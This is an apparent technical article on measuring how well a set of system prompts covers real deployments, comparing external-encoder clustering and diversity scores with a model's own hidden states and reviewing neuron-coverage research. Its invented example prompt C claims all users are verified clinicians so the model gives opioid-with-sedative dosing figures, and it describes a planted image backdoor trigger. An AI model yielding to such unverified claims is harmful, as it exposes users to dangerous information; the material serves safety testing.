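# Measuring test coverage in a language model's own activation space instead of an external embedding

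## What it means for a set of prompts to cover something

Test coverage measures how much of a system, or of the situations it may meet, a set of tests reaches. For ordinary software, the familiar measure is line coverage, the percentage of lines of code that run during the tests. A language model's logic is in billions of numerical weights rather than lines of code, so testers instead ask whether a set of test prompts leaves out any large part of the prompts the model will receive. To answer this, they usually turn each prompt into a vector with a separate model and use the spread of the vectors as a proxy for the breadth of the test.

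The vectors can also come from the model under test, which computes many of them as it processes a prompt. This is harder because the tester has to run the model and needs access to its internals, but the measurement might pick up differences between prompts that change the model's behaviour but are barely visible in the wording.

### Language models, system prompts and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector per token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors to the next layer. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the space of these vectors is the model's activation space. In a chat model, a token's hidden state depends on that token and everything before it, so the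 hidden state at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, and it builds its response one token at a time.

A language model's input usually starts with a system prompt, which sets out the model's role and limits. An operator, such as a company that builds a product on the model, writes the system prompt, and the user writes the rest. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and which ones a model refuses depends partly on the system prompt.

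Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, held the user's request fixed and varied only the system prompt. They wrote eight families of system prompt, including ones that tell the model to answer directly, refuse risky requests, or ask for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity and three wordings per level, for 72 variants in total. They measured a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones separately from its general readiness to refuse. The family of system prompt mainly affected readiness to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, while the effect on telling safe from unsafe was smaller and varied by model. Three of the 13 were proprietary frontier models that responded to only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for those three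 is limited.

That experiment took about 2.4 million responses. An operator can write anything in a system prompt, so nobody can run a full safety test under every possible system prompt. A tester has to choose some, and would like to measure how much they leave out.

Four system prompts, invented for illustration, show what such a number has to get right. Suppose that operators have written them for the same target model, the model under test:

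- **A** sets up a pharmacy assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines.
- **B** is a paraphrase of A, with the same instructions in other words.
- **C** is A plus one sentence at the end, which states that all users are verified clinicians who should get full dosing detail.
- **D** sets up a banking assistant.

Suppose a user asks for the highest dose of an opioid painkiller that a patient can take with a sedative, and under A and B the model gives a cautious general answer and suggests calling a doctor. Under C it gives the figures, and under D it replies that it can only help with banking. A tester who has run A would learn almost nothing more from B, but would miss the riskiest of the four by leaving out C.

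### The three choices behind a coverage figure

A coverage figure such as 80% is meaningful only relative to a reference set, the collection of prompts that defines what there is to cover, for instance a sample of real system prompts from operators. A vector space defines the distance between prompts, so that one test prompt can stand for its neighbours. A counting rule then turns the prompts' positions in that space into a coverage figure. Two testers who differ on any of these three choices will report different figures for the same test prompts, even if neither has made a mistake.

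*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) shows how different the choices can be. There, the things to be covered are the requirements inside a single prompt. The method splits the prompt into requirements and uses a language model to compute how surprising a test is given the prompt. It then repeats the computation with one requirement modified, and counts that requirement as covered if the change in surprise stays below a threshold. The score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. A test suite could score 100 per cent for prompt A and still contain nothing like C.

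The usual way to measure the coverage of a set of prompts relies on an external encoder, a separate model that turns a text into one vector. Many encoders are small transformers that compute a vector for each token and then pool these into one, often by averaging. The standard measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

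1. Encode every prompt in the reference set and in the test set.
2. Cluster the reference vectors, commonly with k-means. The algorithm starts from $K$ centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group is a cell.
3. Assign each test prompt to the cell whose centre is nearest.
4. Report the share of cells that contain at least one test prompt:

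$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cells reached}}{K}$$

5. Look through the empty cells and write test prompts for them.

*Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (Broestl, Struever and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for systems that look up documents before they answer, using chunks of those documents as the reference set. Two of its refinements carry over to system prompts. The first is to discard test questions that lie far from everything in the reference set, which matters because even an irrelevant prompt's vector has a nearest centre. The second is a softer score, equal to one minus the average distance from each reference item to its closest test item, so that a near miss gets partial credit. The paper also warns that no value of the score is ideal in itself. The score is for comparing two test sets against the same reference.

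What empty cells do to a test result can be worked out exactly. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, treat an evaluation as an estimate of average performance over several regions. If region $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of real use and a share $\hat{w}_k$ of the test set, and the system's average score there is $\mu_k$, then the test result is off by

$$\text{bias} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{w}_k - w_k)\,\mu_k .$$

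A region with no tests has $\hat{w}_k = 0$, and adding tests elsewhere does not correct the resulting error. Suppose prompts like C account for a tenth of all deployments and lead to unsafe answers 30 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest. The true rate is then 4.8 per cent, but a test set without any prompts like C will give an estimate of 2 per cent, however many prompts it contains.

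Klearman and colleagues found many gaps of this kind in document search benchmarks. They sorted the documents in a widely used medical benchmark into 326 clusters and found that 26 of them held 17.3 per cent of the documents but received only 1.1 per cent of the test queries. One cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and a single query. Search also worked worse in the thinly tested clusters. Across three benchmarks, including the medical one, 40 to 50 per cent of the regions had no test queries. System prompts may not show the same pattern, but a tester who chooses them by convenience has no reason to expect better coverage.

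Cells have their own weakness, because prompts do not fall into neat groups. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) clustered prompts from public datasets into seven groups with MiniLM, a small encoder, and reported a silhouette score of 0.03. That score runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that a typical point lies about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to its own. Many prompts therefore lie near a border, and changing the number of cells or the random start of k-means could move them into a different cell. The tester also chooses the number of cells, which affects the coverage score. With two cells, A and D alone would give full coverage of the four example prompts.

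### Measuring spread without cells

Some measures compute the spread of a set of vectors directly, without dividing the space into cells. The two in common use both start from the similarity matrix $K$ (no longer the number of cells), whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the cosine similarity between prompts $i$ and $j$.

Geometric diversity is the determinant of this matrix, usually reported as its logarithm:

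$$\text{GD} = \log \det K .$$

The determinant equals the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. The box is large when the vectors point in very different directions, and nearly flat when two of them are almost parallel. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used this measure to judge sets of test images, with features from a separate image network. They took the logarithm because the raw determinant becomes too large for a computer to represent. They also noted that the determinant is zero whenever a set contains an exact duplicate or has more items than the vectors have dimensions. A common fix is to add a tiny constant to the diagonal of $K$, which keeps the logarithm finite.

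Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that tolerates duplicates. For $n$ prompts, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of $K/n$. They are never negative and they sum to 1, so one can treat them as a probability distribution and compute its entropy:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The result is an effective number of distinct prompts. It equals $n$ when the prompts' vectors are all at right angles and 1 when the prompts are all identical.

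The four example prompts show how both measures behave. Suppose an encoder gives A, B and C pairwise similarities of 0.95 and places D at right angles to all three. The Vendi score is then 2.0 and the geometric diversity is −4.9. In effect, there are two kinds of prompt in this space, pharmacy and banking. If another space kept A and B at 0.95 but placed C at right angles to the rest, the Vendi score would rise to 3.0 and the geometric diversity to −2.3. The prompts and formulas are the same in both cases, so whether C adds anything to a test set that already contains A depends on the space.

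Neither measure is coverage in the strict sense, because neither uses a reference set. This is a drawback for a tester, since a set of system prompts for sonnet writers, chess tutors and fictional pirates could score very high and miss everything that real operators deploy. Friedman and Dieng present it as an advantage because many applications have no reference set. The spread measures are best suited to choosing between candidate test sets of the same size, drawn from prompts that the tester already considers relevant.

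### What the encoder decides

These figures all depend on similarities, so the encoder determines what kind of variety they measure. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for such measurements, compares essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. With an encoder trained to capture meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the machine-written ones. With an encoder trained to capture writing style, they were 3.3 and 1.57. (Scores are comparable only when they come from the same encoder.) By these scores, the machine-written essays are about as diverse as the human ones in meaning but less than half as diverse in style.

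*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark by some of the same researchers, gave similar results. It tested whether 21 measures could correctly order datasets built with steadily increasing diversity, scoring each by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For the separation between topics, geometric diversity scored 1.00 on simulated vectors but 0.24 on Wikipedia sentences encoded with MiniLM. The Vendi score did better on real text, averaging 0.77 over the three properties tested. With the style encoder, the measures could not recover topic diversity. Results also varied between encoders trained for meaning. The measure with the best overall result scored 0.80 on topic separation with MiniLM and 0.50 with a much larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The exact values may not carry over to system prompts, which are often far longer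 than the single sentences of 100 to 300 characters tested here, but the advice to confirm that the encoder is sensitive to the property of interest still applies.

A tester of system prompts cares about what the target model will do, and none of these encoders was built to capture that. An encoder trained for meaning should separate the pharmacy prompt from the bank prompt, but it is much less likely to separate A from C, which share a topic and all but one sentence. If the encoder averages over tokens and the added sentence is 20 tokens out of 600, the sentence that changes the model's behaviour contributes about 3 per cent of the average.

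The sentence about clinicians affects the vector even less because it comes at the end of prompt C. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted filler text into documents and measured how far the vector moved. When they added filler a fifth as long as the text to the end, the average similarity to the original stayed at 0.963, 0.968 or 0.999, depending on how the encoder represents word order. The same filler at the beginning lowered it to 0.885, 0.819 and 0.981. The filler was placeholder Latin, so the experiment does not show how much a specific instruction would move the vector, and the encoders are no longer recent. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that newer encoders also represent the first segment of a document much better than the later ones, though the gap is smaller in English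 and Chinese than in other languages. An operator who moved the sentence about clinicians to the top of prompt C could therefore shift its vector noticeably without necessarily changing how the target model responds.

An external encoder may therefore place A, B and C together, so that a test set with A and D appears to cover all four. The case for using the target model's activations instead depends on distance between prompts in activation space tracking differences in the model's behaviour better than distance between the texts does. Experiments can test this. If it is true, C should lie clearly further from A than B does in activation space.

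The main reason to measure coverage in the model's own hidden states is that the model computes its response from them. If two system prompts lead to different responses to the same message, the hidden states must differ somewhere, whereas an external encoder's vectors may not. But hidden states also differ when behaviour does not, for example between prompt A and its French translation, so a distance that adds up all differences may mostly reflect language, length and topic. Whether the differences that affect behaviour stand out from the rest is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the layer and token from which the tester takes the vector.

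There are also reasons to measure coverage in a space outside the model. Klearman and colleagues require that the regions be independent of the system under evaluation, so that the partition does not favour one system over another. A tester who measures each model's coverage in that model's own space loses this common standard. Aghababaeyan and colleagues preferred measures that never run the tested network, because testers often can't access its internals and running it on every candidate input takes a lot of compute. They could also point to neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. It too is computed from the network's internals, and it turned out to be a poor guide to finding faults.

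## Why neuron coverage lost its standing

Neuron coverage began as an analogy with line coverage. A test can reveal a bug in a line of code only if it runs that line, so developers can use the lines that no test has run to decide what to test next. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) sought the same kind of guidance for neural networks. Line coverage does not provide it, because a network runs the same few lines of code for every input. In the 15 networks they tested, which classified images, detected malware or steered cars, ten random inputs always ran all of the code.

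They counted neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. A neuron whose output is zero has no effect on the layers after it, so Pei and colleagues treated a high output as the counterpart of a line that runs. For a test set $T$, a network with neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

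$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The paper prints "for all" instead of "at least one", but only "at least one" fits its text and results.) Where layers work on different scales, each layer's outputs are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each input.

The case for counting neurons rested on the claim that each one tends to pick out its own feature of the input. Pei and colleagues illustrated this with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If a red nose made the network mistake a face for a car, random tests would probably miss the fault, since few of them would include a red nose. But neuron coverage could miss it too. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures cover both neurons, and activating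 both with a single picture doesn't raise the score further.

### The evidence in its favour

In the first results, neuron coverage seemed at least able to distinguish between test sets. Pei and colleagues tested three small networks (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random images covered between 25.7 and 33.1 per cent of the neurons, and the full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent.

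The measure also rose more when the images were more varied. A single image activated about 84 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. A second image therefore added about 10 neurons if it showed the same digit and about 38 if it showed a different one.

The paper's best-known result was a tool that found thousands of inputs on which similar networks disagreed, such as a slightly darkened road scene that made a driving network steer into a guard rail. The tool starts from an input $x$ that all the networks assign to the same class $c$, and changes it step by step to increase

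$$\sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others. Only the last term involves coverage, so the thousands of disagreements are not by themselves evidence that neuron coverage is useful.

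One experiment isolated that term by running the tool on 2,000 digits with $\lambda_2$ set to 0 and then to 1. In each of three repetitions, the change raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 per cent. The altered images also lay 7 to 30 per cent further from their originals, which Pei and colleagues took as a gain in diversity. They considered this gain worth the loss of disagreements, since a tool can produce any number of failing inputs from one fault. That is a sound reason not to count failing inputs, but they measured diversity by adding up pixel differences, which does not show whether the images exposed more faults.

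### Finer criteria, and surprise

*DeepGauge* (2018) objected to the single threshold because neurons differ widely in their normal outputs. Several of its criteria instead use each neuron's normal range, from $\text{low}_n$ to $\text{high}_n$, the lowest and highest outputs of neuron $n$ on the training data.

- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the test set reaches:

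$$\text{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} (\text{number of sections of } n \text{ that } T \text{ reaches})}{k\,|N|}$$

- **Boundary coverage** counts outputs outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\text{low}_n$, then

$$\text{NBC}(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}.$$

A variant called strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper side, $|U|/|N|$.

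- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one test. With $\text{top}_k(x,l)$ for the $k$ most active neurons of layer $l$ on input $x$,

$$\text{TKNC}(T) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{l} \text{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}.$$

These criteria still count neurons one at a time. Kim, Feldt and Yoo took a different approach in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy* (2019). They treated the outputs of a chosen layer as one vector, $a(x)$, and measured how unusual that vector is compared with the vectors of the training data. They had two versions of this measure. The first estimates how densely the training vectors lie around $a(x)$, using only training inputs from the class that the network predicts for $x$, and takes the negative logarithm of that density $\hat f$:

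$$\text{LSA}(x) = -\log \hat f(a(x)).$$

The second is a ratio of distances. Let $x_a$ be the nearest training input of the predicted class, and $x_b$ the training input of any other class that lies nearest to $x_a$. Then

$$\text{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert a(x_a) - a(x_b) \rVert}.$$

A high DSA value means that the input is far from its own class relative to the gap between classes. Surprise coverage divides the range of LSA or DSA values into sections and reports the share that contain at least one test input. It is the early criterion most similar to a measure based on a language model's hidden states, because it compares whole vectors.

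### Ceilings and thresholds

With a low threshold, a few inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100 per cent or close to it. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) cites an experiment by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100 per cent. In Sekhon and Fleming's own runs with a threshold of 0, two inputs covered every neuron of LeNet-1, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have missed the many inputs found later that caused disagreements.

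They proposed a stricter criterion, based on combinations of three neurons in adjacent layers. A set of 550 generated inputs averaged 98.5 per cent on neuron coverage and 31 per cent on the new measure. A near-perfect score is harder to reach on the new measure, but that does not necessarily make it better at showing where the faults are.

A higher threshold also removes the ceiling, but it makes the score depend on an arbitrary number. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports neuron coverage on standard test sets at four thresholds. The table gives the percentages for the three digit networks and for ResNet20, a deeper network that classifies small colour photographs.

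| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| 0.2 | 61.9 | 76.1 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 63.8 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| 0.75 | 23.8 | 59.4 | 67.1 | 14.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the test of ResNet20 looks almost complete and ranks best of the four. At 0.75, it ranks worst, although the network and test images are the same.

Results from different studies are not necessarily comparable even when the threshold is the same. At 0.75, the full MNIST test set covered 23.8 per cent of LeNet-1 in Usman and colleagues' study and 57.7 per cent in DeepXplore. Part of the gap seems to come from which neurons each study counted. The percentages in the table fit networks with ten fewer neurons than DeepXplore's, which suggests that Usman and colleagues left out the ten output neurons, one for each digit. A full test set will activate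 all ten, so counting them raises coverage. The rest of the gap may come from training, since Usman and colleagues' LeNet-1 classified 90.6 per cent of test images correctly and DeepXplore's classified 98.3 per cent.

Usman and colleagues also checked whether the criteria respond to meaningful differences between test sets. They built sets of 800 images, with the number of different digits in each set ranging from one to ten. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100 per cent even for the sets with only one digit. But 11 of the 14 criteria and settings they tried scored highest on the set with all ten digits, so most were sensitive to this obvious kind of variety.

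Another of their experiments is similar to the case of prompts A and C, where one added sentence changes the target model's behaviour. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 training images, so that the network learned to read any digit with the square as a 7. When they replaced a tenth of the images in a test set of 1,000 with images that had the square, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 89.6 per cent, but neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold.

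Boundary coverage did rise. No neuron went outside its training range on more than one image in the original set, but one neuron did so on about 65 images in the altered set, averaged over five runs. The network's activations therefore contained a clear sign of the square, but neuron coverage's counting rule discarded it. This is encouraging for measures that use activations differently, though a white square planted by an attacker during training may leave a much clearer mark than an ordinary sentence does.

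### What happens when tests chase the score

A program can also alter inputs specifically to raise their coverage score. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects a test set in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes computed to make a network fail. They added a term to each method to raise neuron coverage by rewarding even activation across a layer. They then applied the methods to eight networks for digits, photographs and driving scenes, producing 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

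They computed 64 correlations between neuron coverage and each of three desirable properties, across different networks, attack methods and thresholds. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | How they measured it | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
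| Naturalness | Two standard scores for the realism of generated images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The correlation between neuron coverage and defects varied widely even between similar networks. With the same attack method and a threshold of 0.2, it was −0.23 for a five-layer digit network and 0.76 for a ten-layer one.

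A smaller experiment shows how the outputs become skewed. The researchers took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until neuron coverage was about 40 per cent higher. The network then classified 45 per cent of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits look like an 8 to the network was an easy way to raise coverage. The researchers also examined images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

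The share of successful attacks averaged 65 per cent without the extra term and fell steadily to 35 per cent at the term's largest weight. This shows that coverage is a poor target for an attack, but not that test sets with high coverage find fewer faults, because a program that pursues two goals will often do worse on the first than a program that pursues only that one. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not go so far as to call neuron coverage useless.

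A tester who selects from real system prompts avoids this form of the unnatural-input problem, because nobody has distorted the prompts to raise a score. The problem returns if the tester has a program write new prompts for the empty cells, because the program might fill a cell with text that no operator would deploy.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. When a criterion divides the space finely, adversarial examples are spread throughout it, while natural inputs are very sparse. A search for adversarial examples will then find failures almost anywhere in the space, so those successes probably came from the search and not from the coverage it achieved.

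### Coverage and the quality of the network

A second criticism concerns the network itself. Developers hoped that testing and retraining a network for high coverage would make it more robust, meaning harder to fool with small changes to the input. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image networks and retrained each one separately on three kinds of adversarial example, for 100 networks in total. They measured coverage on all 100 with the original test sets.

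Neuron coverage had a rank correlation between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest input change that alters the prediction. Networks with higher coverage therefore tended to be slightly less robust by this measure. The only positive correlation was weak, and it appeared for strong neuron activation coverage on one of the two datasets. Larger increases in coverage from the added examples were also not associated with larger gains in robustness from retraining.

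Dong and colleagues kept the test set fixed and varied the network, whereas a tester usually has one model and has to choose between test sets. Their results are therefore limited evidence about coverage as a way to compare test sets, since a measure could fail to rank networks by robustness and still rank test sets correctly. The results do undermine retraining on high-coverage tests in the hope of a safer network.

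*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared tests generated for coverage with tests from ordinary adversarial attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study and added a larger network and higher-resolution images. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods were worse than the attacks at uncovering defects and improving robustness. Network quality did not rise with coverage, and there was no statistically significant difference between examples that increased coverage and examples that did not. The coverage-driven methods did find some different defects, which retraining on ordinary attacks failed to repair, so they may add something to a test even though their scores are a poor guide to its quality.

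### What later criteria repaired

Neuron coverage is somewhat related to faults. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a rival criterion based on paths through the network, reports that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage both rise when a test set contains more natural errors, but not always when it contains more adversarial examples. System prompts are closer to natural errors than to adversarial examples, because operators write most of them without trying to break anything.

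But many early experiments are hard to interpret because they doubled a test set by adding adversarial examples, then presented the rise in coverage as evidence that the criterion detects faults. These scores never fall when a test set grows, so they were likely to rise whatever inputs were added. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, ran the missing comparison with ordinary inputs. For 5,000 photographs, k-multisection coverage was 58.5 per cent. It rose to 63.8 per cent when they added 5,000 adversarial examples, and to 64.5 per cent when they added 5,000 ordinary photographs instead.

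The same problem affects the cells of a clustered reference set. If a random prompt falls in cell $k$ with probability $w_k$, then $n$ random prompts reach on average a share

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-w_k)^n\right]$$

of the $K$ cells. With 100 equally likely cells, this is 63 per cent for 100 prompts and 95 per cent for 300. A tester who carefully chose 100 prompts and reached 65 per cent of the cells would have done hardly better than chance.

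In their main study, Chen and colleagues compared only test sets of the same size, with 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, including a speech recogniser, and built 500 test sets for each size and attack method by mixing natural and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They checked whether coverage rose with the share of inputs that made the network fail. Neuron coverage and the *DeepGauge* criteria generally did not show even a moderate positive correlation, though strong neuron activation coverage did best among them. Surprise coverage based on LSA had a moderate to very strong positive correlation in more than half of the nine cases.

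This is the best evidence in the early literature that a network's activations can help judge a test set, but it is limited. Adversarial inputs tend to produce unusual activations, so a high surprise score in the mixed sets may only have shown that they contained many adversarial inputs. Chen and colleagues also counted failing inputs rather than faults, so a set with 50 failures from one cause scores higher than a set with ten failures from ten causes.

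Surprise coverage reduces each input to a single number, so two inputs that are equally surprising for unrelated reasons fall in the same section of the range. The tester has to choose a layer and the limits of the range, and Chen and colleagues found no guidance on either choice. The method also requires the training data, which an outside tester of a language model rarely has. A reference set of real system prompts could replace it, but the score would then measure how unusual a prompt is among operators' prompts, not how unfamiliar it is to the target model.

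Yuan, Pang and Wang, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), kept the idea of coverage but made the layer the unit instead of the neuron. Their criterion, NLC, uses the covariances between neurons, which show how much each neuron's output varies over the test set and which neurons vary together. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons and $\Sigma_l$ is its covariance matrix, then

$$\text{NLC}(T) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \left|\Sigma_l(i,j)\right|.$$

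NLC needs no threshold and, unlike neuron coverage, does not treat neurons as independent. Adding more inputs of the same kind should not raise the score much, because it is based on covariance, which is an average. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracks the diversity of both image and text test sets, and that tests generated using it exposed more varied errors.

However, NLC has no upper limit and, like the Vendi score, measures spread without a reference set. Any difference between inputs that greatly changes the activations also raises NLC, so a few very strange inputs could raise it more than many realistic ones. Its correlation with diversity does not show whether that diversity leads to new faults.

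### Four checks for a measure based on activations

The failures of neuron coverage have separate causes, so a new measure could avoid one failure and repeat another. A tester can check for each cause before trusting a score computed from a model's activations.

1. **The score should not saturate.** An arbitrary threshold determined how quickly neuron coverage reached its ceiling. The number of cells, or the distance at which one prompt counts as covering another, can do the same in activation space. To check this, the tester computes the score for random sets of increasing size and repeats the exercise with several settings. If a few dozen prompts come close to the maximum, the score cannot guide the choice of further prompts. If a change of setting reverses the order of two test sets, the order means little.

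2. **The chosen set should beat random sets of equal size.** Larger sets score higher on most of these criteria whatever they contain. The tester should therefore draw many random sets of the same size from the same pool of prompts, and see where the chosen set falls among their scores. A high score with no such comparison may reflect only the number of prompts. The comparison matters for faults as well, because a method that scores higher than random selection but finds no more faults has not earned its cost.

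3. **The score should ignore irrelevant novelty.** White driving scenes and distorted digits raised neuron coverage without making the tests better. For system prompts, the tester can add paraphrases, translations, changes of layout and strings of nonsense, and measure how much each raises the score. Changes that leave the target model's responses the same, as in prompt B, should add much less than a change like the one in C.

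4. **The score should predict faults.** Neuron coverage assumed that a neuron is a unit of behaviour, but many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and behaviour depends on how neurons combine. If each of $n$ neurons is either on or off, there are $2^n$ possible patterns, and a single input that switches them all on gives full coverage. Whether directions or regions in a language model's activation space are better units is a question for experiment. The tester needs many test sets of equal size, the score of each, and the number of distinct faults that each one finds. The faults should include ones that occur with ordinary prompts, since a measure that only detects attacks could pass on adversarial examples and still overlook prompt C.

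The fourth check takes the most work, because someone has to run the target model on every test set, judge the responses and decide which failures share a cause. The first three need few or no judgements of responses, so a tester can use them to rule out a poor measure early. They cannot replace the fourth, because a measure could pass all three and still be unrelated to where the model fails.

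## Recording hidden states and computing a coverage score

To compute a coverage score in activation space, a tester runs the target model on every system prompt in the reference and test sets, keeps one vector per prompt, and then counts cells or measures distances as with an external encoder. The model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the tester has to decide which to keep and how to make the distances between them meaningful.

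### Access

A tester can record hidden states from any model whose weights are public. APIs for proprietary models generally return only text and sometimes token probabilities, so an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation. The developer could run the tester's prompts itself and return the hidden states or just the coverage score, without sharing the weights.

Without cooperation, the tester can record hidden states from a different, open-weight model. That model is an external encoder, because its vectors don't come from the computation that produces the target model's response. It may still be useful, but the tester needs evidence that distances between its vectors correspond to differences in the target model's behaviour.

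Recording takes little compute because the model processes each prompt without generating a response. A vector of 4,096 numbers occupies about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. With 1,000 system prompts and 50 user messages for each, storing one vector per conversation requires 0.4 gigabytes for a single layer and 13 gigabytes for all layers of a 32-layer model. Storing a vector for every token would multiply these sizes by the average prompt length in tokens.

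### Which token to read

Reading the hidden state at the end of the system prompt takes the least work, since it needs only one run per system prompt and no user messages. However, the model has not processed a request at that point, so the hidden state may reflect that prompt C mentions clinicians but not what that means for a question about opioids.

The last token of the input, just after the user's message, is a better default position for recording hidden states. In a chat model, this token is normally a marker that opens the model's turn. The marker is the same in every conversation, so differences between hidden states there come from the earlier text. The model also computes the first token of its response at this position.

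There is good evidence that this position carries information about the response. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict which questions a model would get wrong, using the hidden state before the model had produced any output. They scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hard question as harder than a randomly chosen easy one. Guessing scores 0.5. On a benchmark of questions about images, the AUC was 0.94 for one model and 0.91 for another.

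In *Clotho*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last input token for eight tasks, such as fixing typos and classifying news articles. Each task had fixed instructions, and only the item to process changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states formed tight groups by task, with a silhouette score of 0.96 out of 1. The two closest groups both involved spelling mistakes. Instructions therefore seem to strongly affect the last token's hidden state, as a tester of system prompts needs. But each task had only one wording, so the result does not show whether two wordings of the same instructions, like A and B, would produce hidden states that are close together.

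A tester can also generate a response and average the hidden states over it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They wrote five system prompts per role and combined each with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role and about 330,000 per model. This average captures what the model does while responding, but it takes far more compute, and it partly reflects the wording of the particular response. Lu and colleagues discarded responses in which the model did not take on the role. That made sense for a study of roles, but a coverage test should keep them, because operators still deploy system prompts that the model ignores.

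### Isolating the effect of the system prompt

At the end of the user's message, the hidden state reflects both the system prompt and the message. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the message matters a great deal. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In three models, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. But in responses to ordinary chat messages, the role directions explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the total variation, and the rest probably came from content and syntax.

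If each system prompt came with a different user message, much of the distance between two system prompts would really be distance between messages. The tester should therefore use the same set of messages $U$ for all of them, and compute a difference vector for each system prompt $s$:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big[h(s,u) - h(\varnothing,u)\big].$$

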